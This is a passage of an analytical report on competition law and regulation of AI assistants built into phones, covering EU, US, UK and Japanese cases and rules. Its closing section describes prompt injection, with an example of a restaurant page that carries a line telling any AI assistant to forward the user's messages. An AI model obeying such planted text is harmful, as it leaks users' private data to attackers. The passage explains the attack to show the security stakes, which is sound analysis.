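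In October 2025 Italy's highest administrative court applied these rules and upheld the finding of abuse. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* explains that the judges found no real justification for the refusal, even after allowing Google time to develop a template. JuicePass had stayed off Android Auto throughout 2020 and early 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing fast, which limited Enel X's chance to build its user base. The authority had to recalculate the fine to cover only the period until 5 April 2021, when Google issued the final template.

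For assistants, the main dispute would be over what counts as the platform. Android as a whole is plainly open to other companies' apps, but in the first half of 2026 Google reserved Computer Control, which lets an assistant operate other apps, for Gemini. Google would argue that it built the feature for its own use, so *Bronner* applies and a rival must show that it cannot do business without access. ChatGPT's success would make that very hard to show. A rival would answer that the feature is just one part of an open platform. The Italian court's view that Android Auto extends Android into the car gives this answer some support. If the rival won on this point, Google would need evidence that sharing the feature would make phones less secure, not just a general warning.

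### Where American and European law differ

American courts are much less willing to order access. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist has no general duty to help its competitors. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell that rival lift tickets even at the full retail price. The Court saw this as giving up profit to hurt a rival. An AI company could use this exception if a platform owner withdrew access it had profitably provided, but probably not to demand a function the AI company had never had.

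| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Monopoly power, or enough power over the first product to force buyers to take the second | Dominance, which a share above 50% normally indicates |
| Foreclosure | For platform software, the plaintiff must prove harm to competition that outweighs the benefits | The authority must prove that the conduct can exclude rivals, but not that it has done so |
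| Justification | A specific benefit, which the plaintiff must then rebut or outweigh | The company must prove necessity, or benefits to consumers that offset the harm |
| Refusing access | Rarely illegal unless the company ends profitable cooperation | Can be illegal if the company built the platform for others too |

In the EU, a company that defends its conduct on efficiency grounds has to meet four conditions: the efficiency gains must result from the conduct, be impossible without it, and offset the harm to consumers, and some effective competition must remain. Defenders of integration have good arguments that joint design improves an assistant, but they would find it harder to prove that the improvement depends on keeping rivals out.

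Market definition may matter as much as the burden of proof. In the Android case, the Commission found Google dominant in app stores for Android phones alone, which left out Apple's App Store. An American court rejected Epic's proposed iPhone-only market for apps. So competition between iPhones and Android phones is a strong defence in the United States but may count for much less in Europe. But Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* reports that the Commission will examine whether competition for the main product restrains a company in its aftermarkets, so evidence about people switching phones is still relevant.

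That policy comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which have applied since October. According to White & Case, the 2024 draft would have presumed that some kinds of tying were harmful and left the company to disprove the harm. The Commission softened those presumptions in the final version. The guidelines bind only the Commission, as the Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority's *The Commission published guidelines on the assessment of abuse* (2026) notes, although national courts may use them as a guide.

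Both systems are slow. The American case against Microsoft took more than four years from the complaint to the approved settlement, and Netscape did not recover. More than seven years passed between Enel X's first request and the final Italian judgment. More than 13 years passed between the first Android complaint and the ruling of July 2026, and ChatGPT did not exist for most of that time.

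## Antitrust disputes over AI built into phones

No court has decided whether a company breaks competition law by favouring one AI assistant on a phone. The closest American judgment is about Google's search engine, and the judge dealt with Gemini only when he chose the remedy. Elon Musk's companies sued over an assistant on the iPhone but dropped their claims against Apple before any trial.

### Google's payments for search defaults

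In August 2024, after a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in web search and in the text ads shown with search results. Google handled nearly 90% of American searches in 2020, and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) quotes his findings at length. As the winning party, the Department stresses what helps its case, but it also contends that Google leaves most of the factual findings unchallenged.

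Google's contracts with Apple and other browser companies made it the default search engine. On Android, Google tied the Play Store to its search box and Chrome, much as in the European case, and barred phone makers and networks that shared its search revenue from preinstalling a rival search engine. Half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts, with the Android contracts alone covering at least 19.4%.

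Google argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it leaves the other company free to deal with rivals. Judge Mehta relied on the 2001 Microsoft decision and looked at how people reach search engines in practice. Users could go to a rival by themselves, but he found that "they rarely do". Neeva, a start-up, built its own web index and an AI ranking system, and could answer 60% of queries without outside help. It closed within four years, partly because it could not get an efficient route to users.

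Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, and Mehta found that the payments also discouraged Apple from launching a search engine that it had the capacity to build. He counted this as a separate harm from existing rivals' loss of default positions.

Mehta gave great weight to the search data that rivals lost. He found that Bing's quality on Windows computers had come close to Google's, partly because of the extra searches Bing gets as the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. Hunt Allcott and colleagues' estimate of how much Google's data would improve Bing suggests a smaller effect. Allcott and his coauthor Matthew Gentzkow have filed their own brief in the appeal.

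### What the remedy changes for Gemini

The two sides finished gathering evidence for the first trial in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the 2025 remedies hearing, AI had become central to the case. Mehta wrote that AI chatbots that could draw on a search index did a similar job to search engines, and called them "a potential threat to Google's dominance". An Apple executive testified that AI companies might threaten Google more in the coming years than its existing search rivals did.

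This led Mehta to cover AI products in his order, so that Google could not repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. Google itself had proposed extending the contract rules to AI. The rules in Mehta's September 2025 opinion apply to Google's agreements with phone makers, phone networks and browser companies.

| Term in an agreement | Position under the remedy |
|---|---|
| A maker gets the Play Store only if it also installs Gemini | Forbidden |
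| Google pays a maker for installing Search only if it also installs Gemini | Forbidden |
| A maker must keep Gemini in place for more than a year to receive its payments | Forbidden |
| A maker that installs Gemini may not install a rival AI product | Forbidden |
| Google pays a maker to install Gemini for up to a year, with rivals allowed | Permitted |

Google can therefore keep paying Samsung to install Gemini, as long as Samsung stays free to install other assistants. Samsung has added Perplexity to the Galaxy S26, although it might have done so without the judgment.

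The judgment's rules cover contracts but not the operating system. Samsung could ship phones with ChatGPT beside Gemini, but the judgment would not give ChatGPT access to Computer Control, the Android function that lets Gemini place an order in another app. The rules also have little effect on Google's own Pixel phones, because Google can install Gemini there without anyone else's agreement.

Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors. They will get a single copy of certain data from its web index, along with some data on what users search for and choose. For five years, they can also buy Google's search results to show their own users. A competitor may use this service for up to 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit then falls to push it to build its own system. An AI company can qualify if it meets security and privacy standards and plans to invest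 in competing with Google in search. The data would help an assistant answer a question about today's news, but not carry out a task such as ordering dinner.

### Why Google may still pay

The Justice Department wanted to ban nearly all of Google's search-related payments to distributors. Judge Mehta accepted that a ban could stimulate competition by making distributors look elsewhere for income. He also acknowledged that, without a ban, distributors would have reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. For example, if Google earned $100 from a phone user's searches and a rival would earn $50 from the same user, the rival would have to pay the phone maker 72% of its revenue to match a 36% share from Google.

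The judge nevertheless refused to ban the payments because a ban might harm the companies that rely on them, and in turn related markets and consumers. He admitted that he could not predict this harm with certainty, but thought the risk "reason enough not to proceed". He was more willing to let the payments continue because AI companies had more money to compete than traditional search engines did. He also said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

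Mehta's confidence had some basis, because investors who had avoided search start-ups were by then funding AI on a huge scale. But even a well-funded company has to recover what it pays for a default position, which is harder if Google earns more from each user. Mehta also rejected a forced sale of Chrome because he did not find a strong enough causal link between the illegal contracts and Google's dominance to justify it.

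### The appeals

Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, the remedies last six years, and Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. Google contests the definition of the search market, which excludes specialised services such as the travel site Expedia. It also says it won its contracts by offering the best product at the best price. In October it told the appeals court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

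Google also objects to sharing data with AI companies, arguing that AI was not part of the markets it was found to have monopolised. The U.S. Department of Justice responds by citing the Microsoft case, in which the appeals court upheld an order to disclose technical information to makers of server software, although Microsoft's failure to disclose it had played no part in the finding of liability. Google's proposal to cover AI in the contract rules weakens its objection, although a company can consistently accept limits on its contracts and object to sharing its data.

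Google does not dispute that its Android contracts were exclusive. If the appeals court cleared the browser contracts, the government would still argue that the Android contracts justify the judgment, so the Android part of the ruling is the most secure for phones. A Google victory on the definition of the search market would threaten the ruling more, because the finding that Google has a search monopoly depends on that definition.

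The federal and state governments have also appealed, seeking the payment ban. They rely on a 1961 Supreme Court decision about the chemical company du Pont. In their reading, a court must first identify which remedies would restore competition, and may consider harm to other companies only when choosing among them. The states warn that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Mehta cited AI as a reason not to ban the payments, but the Justice Department now argues that AI makes a ban more urgent, because Google could use its monopoly profits to fend off AI rivals while they are still new.

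Both sides want the appeal decided quickly and have jointly asked the court to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They still disagree about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the lower court the governments' proposed measures go beyond that court's order.

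### Musk's companies against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025, X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, has since absorbed both plaintiffs, and xAI now operates as SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs accused Apple of conspiring with OpenAI to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots by building only ChatGPT into the iPhone, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit* (Bonk, 2026) reports that they also accused Apple of suppressing apps like Grok in the App Store.

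The companies argued that Apple feared "super apps" that work the same way on any phone. The US government makes the same argument in its case against Apple. X is an unusual plaintiff for this argument because Musk has said he wants to turn X into a super app.

Apple and OpenAI answered that their agreement was never exclusive, that Apple could add other assistants to Siri, and that any iPhone owner could download Grok. App Store rankings partly support them. The app from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became the top free iPhone app in the United States in January 2025, soon after Apple put ChatGPT into Siri. The agreement therefore did not keep all of OpenAI's rivals from the top, though one app's success does not show that Apple ranked every app fairly.

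In his search ruling, Mehta treated browser companies' contracts with Google as exclusive even though the companies had some freedom to distribute its rivals. A right to deal with others therefore does not settle whether a contract is exclusive. The Texas plaintiffs could have added that ChatGPT was still the only outside assistant in Siri by September 2026, more than two years after Apple announced the arrangement.

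The plaintiffs would have had more trouble showing that enough business was at stake. Google's contracts covered half of American searches, but only some of the requests made to Siri went to ChatGPT. If, for example, 5% of the questions Americans ask chatbots went through Siri, the arrangement would keep rivals from that 5%, a tenth of the share in the Google case. The plaintiffs would have needed evidence that the real share was much larger, or that requests made through the phone were especially valuable for improving an assistant.

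Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the claims in November 2025. His brief order expressed no view on their merits and left the arguments for a later stage, when the court could consider evidence.

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple. They gave no reasons in the filing and did not say whether the companies had settled, Reuters reports. The next day OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the agreement behind the request, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. OpenAI argued that the agreement's terms might undermine the remaining claims. If Apple had promised Grok a place in Siri, for example, xAI would find it harder to argue that ChatGPT's place shut Grok out.

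Judge Pittman ordered a copy of the settlement for his private review, Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms* reports. He then decided that OpenAI could not see it because it was not relevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. The public therefore does not know whether Apple paid money, changed its treatment of Grok or gave up nothing.

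The claims that OpenAI monopolised chatbots remain (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). OpenAI calls the case harassment by Musk, who co-founded the company and left. The growth of rival services such as Gemini may help its defence. In July, before the plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple, Apple sued OpenAI, its supposed co-conspirator, over trade secrets.

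Even a judgment against OpenAI would not settle the main question about phones, which is whether Apple may reserve functions for Siri, or Google for Gemini. OpenAI supplies an assistant but does not control the iPhone, so the remaining claims concern how it used its agreement with Apple.

### Apple's agreement to build on Gemini

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said that Apple, after careful evaluation, had chosen Google's technology as the most capable foundation. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and its own private cloud system. The companies did not give a price or mention exclusivity in the announcement.

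The figure of about $1 billion a year comes from Bloomberg, which had reported in 2025 that Apple was also considering models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk, whose companies were still suing Apple at the time, objected that the agreement gave Google too much power because it already had Android and Chrome.

Scott Morton wants the European Commission to investigate the agreement, partly because Google could return Apple's $1 billion through its search payments to Apple, which exceed $20 billion a year. Raising those payments by 5% would refund the full amount and take Apple's share of search revenue from 36% to about 37.8%. A rival model supplier would then be competing against a free product, although the published price would look normal. Mehta's one-year limit on Google's default agreements may make such an adjustment easier, since it gives the companies a regular occasion to discuss the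 payments. There is no public evidence that they have adjusted the payments this way. Scott Morton has taken part in the wider dispute, joining other scholars in a brief in the search appeal.

Defenders can reply that Apple is buying a component, as it does when it buys camera lenses. The purchase may have increased competition among assistants, since the alternative might have been another year of the old Siri. Madhavi Singh's objection that models are more like infrastructure than components matters more if Google supplies the technology behind the built-in assistants on both main phone systems.

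The harm from lost data that Mehta found in search looks weaker here. If Siri's requests stay on Apple's devices and servers, as the companies describe, Google does not learn from them as it did from Safari searches. Rival AI companies lose a large customer, but they can still sell to others and reach iPhone owners through their own apps.

Mehta's finding that Google's payments helped keep Apple, a potential competitor, out of search gives investigators a better reason to look. They could ask whether cheap access to Gemini now discourages Apple from building its own models. An ordinary purchase can have that effect too, because a company that buys a good part has less need to make one. The purchase would look more like the search arrangement if Google had linked the price of its models to the search payments, or if Apple had promised not to use other suppliers or develop a replacement. Investigators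 would need the contracts to settle those points, and a competition authority has the power to demand them.

The American remedy is a poor fit for the agreement because it stops Google from using contracts to secure an exclusive place for the Gemini app, whereas Apple is distributing Siri under its own name.

### The same complaint about WhatsApp

A company can also favour its own assistant without controlling the phone. Meta owns the messaging app WhatsApp and has built its assistant, Meta AI, into it. Other AI companies let WhatsApp users message their assistants through an interface that connects businesses' systems to the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that banned general-purpose assistants from the interface, leaving only its own.

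Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for adding Meta AI to WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban during the investigation, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers the following month. The Commission opened its own investigation in December, initially leaving Italy to the national authority.

In March 2026 Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but the Commission decided that this was in practice the same as banning them. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order came less than eight months after Meta changed its policy, whereas Enel X waited more than seven years for a final judgment on Android Auto.

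The European Commission could act quickly because an interim order requires only an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm. It has not made a final decision on whether Meta broke the law. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest, according to the Associated Press (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera (2026), the Commission's competition chief, hopes to decide the case before then.

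Meta complains that the Commission has let OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free that European businesses pay for. The complaint has some merit, since assistants may send far more messages than an ordinary shop. But the Commission restored the terms that Meta had offered until October 2025. In its full decision, published in October 2026, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

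The Commission has an easier case against Meta than it would have in a similar dispute about phones, because Meta withdrew access that other companies already had. The Commission could describe WhatsApp's interface as infrastructure that Meta had built for other companies and opened to them, which brings the case close to the Android Auto judgment. On phones, there is no earlier access to restore, because downloaded assistants have never been able to use Computer Control or Siri's index.

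Meta appealed the Commission's interim order to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May. The appeal will test a power that the Commission has used only twice under its current rules. *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe, says Meta may argue that the case was not urgent or that there was no risk of irreparable harm. It also points to a precedent that is unfavourable to the Commission. In 2001 the Commission imposed a similar order on IMS Health, a supplier of data on medicine sales, and the court suspended it within a few months.

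## Rules that require platform owners to give access

Competition law settles disputes about access one at a time, usually after the harm has begun. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) lists duties in advance and does not require the Commission to prove dominance and harm in each case. Once the Commission names a company a gatekeeper, the company has six months to comply.

The main argument for access rules is that they work faster than competition cases. Scott Morton, who fears that AI services could soon tip to Google, says such cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. She also thinks it is cheaper to stop a monopoly from forming than to undo one. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), a report on the DMA's first two years, says that competition cases would have cost more and taken much longer to bring the same changes, if they had brought them at all. The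 Commission was assessing its own work, but the older Android case supports its claim about delay, since Google did not have to change its licences until more than five years after the first complaint.

The drawback of this speed is that companies lose the efficiency defence they have in competition cases, so arguing that integration makes assistants cheaper and better does little to help them legally. In a 2025 decision on Apple, quoted by Wolters Kluwer, the Commission wrote that the legislator had "explicitly rejected" a case-by-case study of effects. The DMA will therefore sometimes force a company to open a function even though keeping it to itself hurt nobody. Its supporters accept this because they expect delay to do more harm.

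A fixed list can also miss conduct that its drafters did not foresee. The DMA regulates WhatsApp, but none of its duties clearly entitles an AI company to reach users there. When Meta shut out rival assistants, the Commission turned to competition law and was able to act quickly.

### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) of the DMA covers operating systems. A gatekeeper must give other companies, free of charge, effective interoperability with "the same hardware and software features" that its own services or hardware can use.

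The duty applies only to companies the Commission has designated. A company normally qualifies if its annual EU sales are at least €7.5 billion or its market value is at least €75 billion, and it runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short of these thresholds, as it did with iPadOS. By April 2026 it had designated seven companies and four operating systems: Google Android, iOS, iPadOS and Windows.

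Samsung is not a gatekeeper, so Article 6(7) does not require it to share functions that it adds to its own phones. Microsoft is a gatekeeper, so it could not give its Copilot assistant a Windows function that it denies to ChatGPT.

The duty covers a feature if the operating system controls access to it and the gatekeeper's own products can use it. Because the rule guarantees equal treatment, rivals cannot demand a feature that the gatekeeper's own services do not have. A gatekeeper can therefore avoid the duty by withholding a feature from its own services, as Apple has done by keeping Siri AI off iPhones in the EU.

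The duty is also limited to the operating system. The Commission's Android order covers Gemini Nano, the small model that comes with the phone, but does not require Google to give rivals access to the larger Gemini models in its data centres.

Scott Morton argues that Apple could not pass responsibility to Google by using a Google model. If Siri uses an iOS function while running on a model based on Gemini, Apple must offer that function to assistants that run on other models, because Apple still decides how the parts fit together.

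Access to these features must be free, but the DMA lets Google charge for search data under a price formula that the European Commission set on the same day as the Android order. Providers of chatbots that offer search can buy this data from January 2027, according to the Commission.

The main exception lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect integrity, meaning that the system keeps working as it should. The gatekeeper has to justify these measures. The Commission read the exception narrowly in its 2025 decision on Apple. It said that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as further grounds and rejected them, and that a gatekeeper cannot exclude other companies merely because it does not trust them, since nobody else can verify its trust. Other EU laws on data protection and product security still apply to whoever gets access.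 The Android order seems to relax the Commission's narrow reading, because it lets Google limit five of the 11 features to assistants that pass a certification process.

### The 2025 decisions on Apple

The Commission can open "specification proceedings" to spell out what a gatekeeper must do to comply with a duty, and it has six months to finish them. The resulting order is binding, but the proceedings cannot end in a fine because they do not decide whether the company has broken the law.

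The Commission first used this power for Article 6(7) in two decisions on Apple, issued on 19 March 2025. One covered nine iOS features, mainly for connected devices such as smartwatches, headphones and televisions, including quick pairing and the display of notifications on a watch. The other set rules for how Apple handles developers' requests for access, including rules on documentation and response times. Apple appealed to the EU's General Court later that year.

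The Commission wrote that the question of who would benefit "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", in this case Apple, according to Wolters Kluwer. This reasoning would apply equally to a company that makes an AI assistant.

According to the Commission's review, apps from other companies can now set off an alarm or send an emergency text message even when the iPhone is switched off. But in April 2026, 13 months after the decisions, the Commission still listed access for makers of smartwatches and earbuds among the benefits it expected soon.

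The decisions matter most to AI companies that sell devices. Smart glasses or OpenAI's planned hardware could pair more easily with an iPhone in the EU and show its notifications. A downloaded assistant gains much less, because the decisions do not cover Siri's index of the phone or control of other apps. The Commission had issued no comparable list of features for assistants on the iPhone by July 2026, when Scott Morton called iOS "the remaining gap".

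### The Android order

The Commission's second use of Article 6(7) specification was its first for AI services.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | The Commission opens proceedings on Android |
| 27 April 2026 | It publishes draft measures for comment |
| 16 July 2026 | It adopts the binding order |
| 1 August 2027 | Google's deadline for most measures, which are due in the next major version, Android 18 |
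| 1 August 2028 | Google's deadline for letting several assistants' wake words work at once, due in Android 19 |

The Commission adopted the order 170 days after opening the proceedings, but users will wait longer for the changes. The draft would have required most of them by 1 January 2027, and the final order gives Google seven more months. Google has had to comply with Article 6(7) since March 2024, so rivals could wait more than three years from then to get access. Because the law set the duty in advance, the Commission avoided a long argument about market power and harm, but Google still did not open these functions on its own.

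The order's general duties apply to all 11 features. The most important is equal effectiveness, which means that a rival's access must work as well as Google's own. If Gemini responded to its wake word in half a second but a rival took two seconds because Android handled its request differently, Google would not meet this standard, even though the rival had access. Google also may not add unnecessarily cumbersome settings or extra steps. Scott Morton sees this rule as a lesson from earlier remedies, under which platforms used repeated permissions and warnings to put people off their choices.

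Google cannot limit access to the phone's default assistant. A user could keep Gemini as her default and still let Claude operate her delivery app. She has to consent to each assistant's access.

When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must offer the function to rivals as soon as its own services on the phone can use it. Without this duty, Google could comply with the order in 2027 and put rivals at a disadvantage again with the next update. An entirely new feature would fall outside the order, though Article 6(7) would still cover it. If the two sides disagreed about what the article required, the Commission might need new proceedings.

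Google must also provide documentation and technical help, and let developers test the access before they offer it to users.

### What phone makers may still do

The European Commission says phone makers may still preinstall apps, sell default positions, change Android's appearance and add their own software. Their changes must not obstruct the access that Google has to provide.

Even with equal technical access, a rival could still be at a disadvantage to Gemini on a phone whose maker has sold Google the default position. The order does not address that advantage because Article 6(7) covers what an assistant can do, while other rules cover which assistant is the default.

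The order does not require phone makers to add hardware. Its wake-word measure covers only phones that already have the necessary low-power chip, so some cheap phones will not offer the feature. This answers one objection, that the order would make phones more expensive.

### Checking that Google complies

Checking for equal effectiveness is harder than requiring it. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the order, the final version made checking harder in two ways.

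The Commission's April draft told Google to create or open an interface, a set of documented commands through which one program uses another, so that developers could register their own sound models for wake words. The July order requires only that developers be able to register them. An outsider can test an interface by sending it a command and comparing the result with the documentation. To test whether developers can register their models, the Commission may have to measure how rival assistants and Gemini behave on real phones.

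The looser wording has some merit. Android changes every year, so an order that named particular interfaces could soon be out of date, and it could stop Google from replacing a poor design with a better one. The order still requires complete documentation of any relevant interface, so the change in wording matters most where Google chooses another method.

Second, the draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports, including monthly ones, but the final order requires them only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer compares the draft to a fire alarm, which anyone can set off, and the final order to a police patrol, which depends on officers being in the right place. An AI company knows better than the Commission what its assistant needs, so if the monthly reports were public, it could spot a gap before Google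 had finished the work.

If Google fails to comply, the Commission has to open a separate case, which can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide annual sales. These cases have been slow. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven and finished three. It fined Apple in one and Meta in another, and made no finding against Apple in the third. Its investigation of Google's search results began in March 2024 and ended with a fine in July 2026. An Android case that took as long could delay a remedy until close to 2030.

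### Google's appeal

Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* reports that Google confirmed on 29 September 2026 that it is challenging both July orders at the EU's General Court. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It also argues that Android is already open to other services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

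That does not answer the Commission's complaint, which is about the functions that a rival cannot use once installed. A stronger argument for Google may be that some of the 11 features are its own products that merely run on Android, because Article 6(7) covers only features that the operating system controls. The court has not yet ruled on how far the duty applies to AI.

An appeal does not automatically suspend an EU order. Google would have to ask for a suspension and show, among other things, that the order would cause it serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Unless it gets one, it has to keep working towards the August 2027 deadline while the case continues.

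### No amendment for AI, and no designated assistant

The Commission published its review of the DMA on 28 April 2026, the day after the draft Android measures. A sizeable group of respondents wanted a revision, and many asked for the law to cover AI and cloud computing more fully. The Commission concluded that the DMA does not need amending, because gatekeepers had been complying for only two years and it thought the existing powers could deal with AI.

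The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a question-and-answer page, lists the AI issues that respondents and regulators raised: equal access to operating systems, self-preferencing, access to data, dependence on a few cloud providers, and cooperation among regulators. The Commission can update some duties without a new law, and says it will consider doing so for AI.

It has not used one power that the DMA already contains. The law lists virtual assistants among the ten kinds of service it can regulate, but the Commission has never designated one, as Constantin reports. Article 6(7) protects rival assistants anyway, because it applies to the operating system. Designating Siri or Gemini would add other duties:

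- **A choice screen.** The DMA's rule on defaults makes a gatekeeper ask users which assistant they want only if its own assistant is a designated service. Neither Siri nor Gemini is, so phone owners in the EU get choice screens for browsers and search engines but none for assistants.
- **Access to the assistant itself.** Article 6(7) also covers features that a designated assistant controls. A delivery company could demand that Gemini connect to its app as well as it connects to Google's own services.

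In March 2026, European commercial broadcasters asked the Commission to designate smart-television systems and assistants including Siri. They urged it to use its power to designate services below the usual thresholds, as it had with the iPad.

The Commission says it will assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. It first has to decide whether each service is separate or part of something it has already designated, such as Android. Designation could also affect the companies that the Android order is meant to help. The DMA defines a virtual assistant broadly, as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls connected devices. ChatGPT increasingly fits that description, and it very probably has more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI could therefore become a gatekeeper without owning an operating system.

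Scott Morton hopes that the Android order will also draw AI investment to Europe. She notes that American companies receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups and EU companies 6%, and that the United States has no law comparable to the DMA. She argues that entrepreneurs will prefer to work where they can be sure of reaching phone users. But the order helps any company that serves users in the EU, wherever it is based. It therefore gives a firm in San Francisco a much stronger reason to sell in Europe than to move there.

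### Britain and Japan

The United Kingdom and Japan have also passed laws for large digital platforms.

| | European Union | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Digital Markets Act, duties in force since March 2024 | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Mobile Software Competition Act, in full force since 18 December 2025 |
| Access to operating-system features | Duty written into the law | Duty only if the regulator imposes one | Duty written into the law |
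| Main defence for refusing | Integrity of the system | Benefits to users that outweigh the harm | Security and privacy, among others |
| Result for assistants | 11 Android features, most by August 2027 | No rule in the 2025 designation | Another assistant can use the iPhone's side button |

The British system lies between competition law and the DMA. The CMA first investigates whether a company has lasting market power in a digital activity. If so, it gives the company strategic market status and can then write rules for that company alone, provided they are proportionate. The company can defend a breach by showing that its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm, and that it could not provide those benefits any other way. A company could therefore use this argument to defend integration in Britain, but not under the DMA.

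In October 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Apple and Google strategic market status covering operating systems, app stores and browsers. The status lasts five years but imposes no duties by itself. The same month, the CMA gave Google strategic market status in search, which covers the AI answers in its search results but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA said it would keep Gemini under review. In February 2026, it announced commitments from both companies on app stores, including an Apple process for handling developers' requests for access to iOS features. British AI companies can request access through that process, but they don't have the legal right to access that AI companies serving the EU have.

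Japan's law is closer to the DMA. Designated companies must not prevent others from using operating-system features at equivalent performance, according to an official outline on the government site Japanese Law Translation. Wolters Kluwer's *Japan’s Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines* lists apps as the products this rule protects, while the DMA's duty expressly covers hardware makers too. Japan also gives platform owners more room to refuse access. They may take exceptional measures to protect security and privacy, according to Clifford Chance's *Japan opens up competition on mobile platforms* (2024), whereas the Commission has rejected security and privacy as separate grounds for refusal under Article 6(7).

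Apple responded with iOS 26.2, which lets iPhone users in Japan set the side button to open another company's voice app, according to Apple's *Changes to iOS in Japan*. Developers can also request access to further features through a form. MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Lets iPhone Users in Japan Replace Siri With Third-Party Assistants* (2025) reports that the button option works only for users who are in Japan and have an Apple account registered there.

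"Replace" is too strong a word for this change. In *iOS 26.2*, a blog post written before the release, the developer Michael Tsai noted that Apple offered rivals no way to set a wake word. He also expected that a rival assistant would start listening only after its app had opened and would then leave the user in that app, whereas Siri works on top of whatever is on the screen. The change makes it easier for the driver to start a rival assistant, but it does not let that assistant find her usual dish or place the food order.

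The Japanese rule on equivalent performance looks broad enough to support a demand for those functions too, but no public decision has applied it to assistants. Apple planned to launch Siri AI on iPhones in Japan but not in the EU, even though both require equivalent access. Japan's security and privacy exception may explain the difference, since it gives Apple a ground for refusing rivals access that the European Commission does not accept.

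Eight Japanese industry groups, including the Mobile Content Forum, have already complained about the law's results in other areas. In August 2026 they said that it was not meeting its aims, because alternative app stores and payment systems had not caught on, and called for proper enforcement (ケータイ Watch, *「スマホ新法」施行半年も代替アプリストア・決済浸透せず、MCFなどが法の適正な執行を訴え*, 2026). The groups represent businesses that would gain from stricter rules, and eight months is a short time for people to change how they get their apps.

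## Whether security justifies closed access, and what forced access costs

Japan's law accepts security as a reason to refuse access to a phone's functions, but the European Commission's 2025 reading of the DMA does not. Apple and Google object that opening their systems creates a danger particular to AI assistants, which hostile text can hijack.

### How text can hijack an assistant

Suppose the driver asks for her usual order, and the assistant opens the delivery app and reads the restaurant's page. Someone has added a sentence to the page telling any AI assistant to forward the user's latest messages to a certain address. The language model receives the driver's request and the page as one stream of text and cannot reliably distinguish her instructions from the page's, so it may forward the messages. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. An attacker can do it without touching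 the phone, by putting text where an assistant will read it, such as in an email, a calendar invitation or a product review.

The harm depends on what the assistant can read and do. Simon Willison, the programmer who named the attack, argued in 2025 that the danger comes from combining private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. A chatbot app that only answers typed questions usually lacks at least one of these. An assistant that orders dinner has all three, because it needs the driver's order history, the restaurant's page and the power to act in the delivery app.

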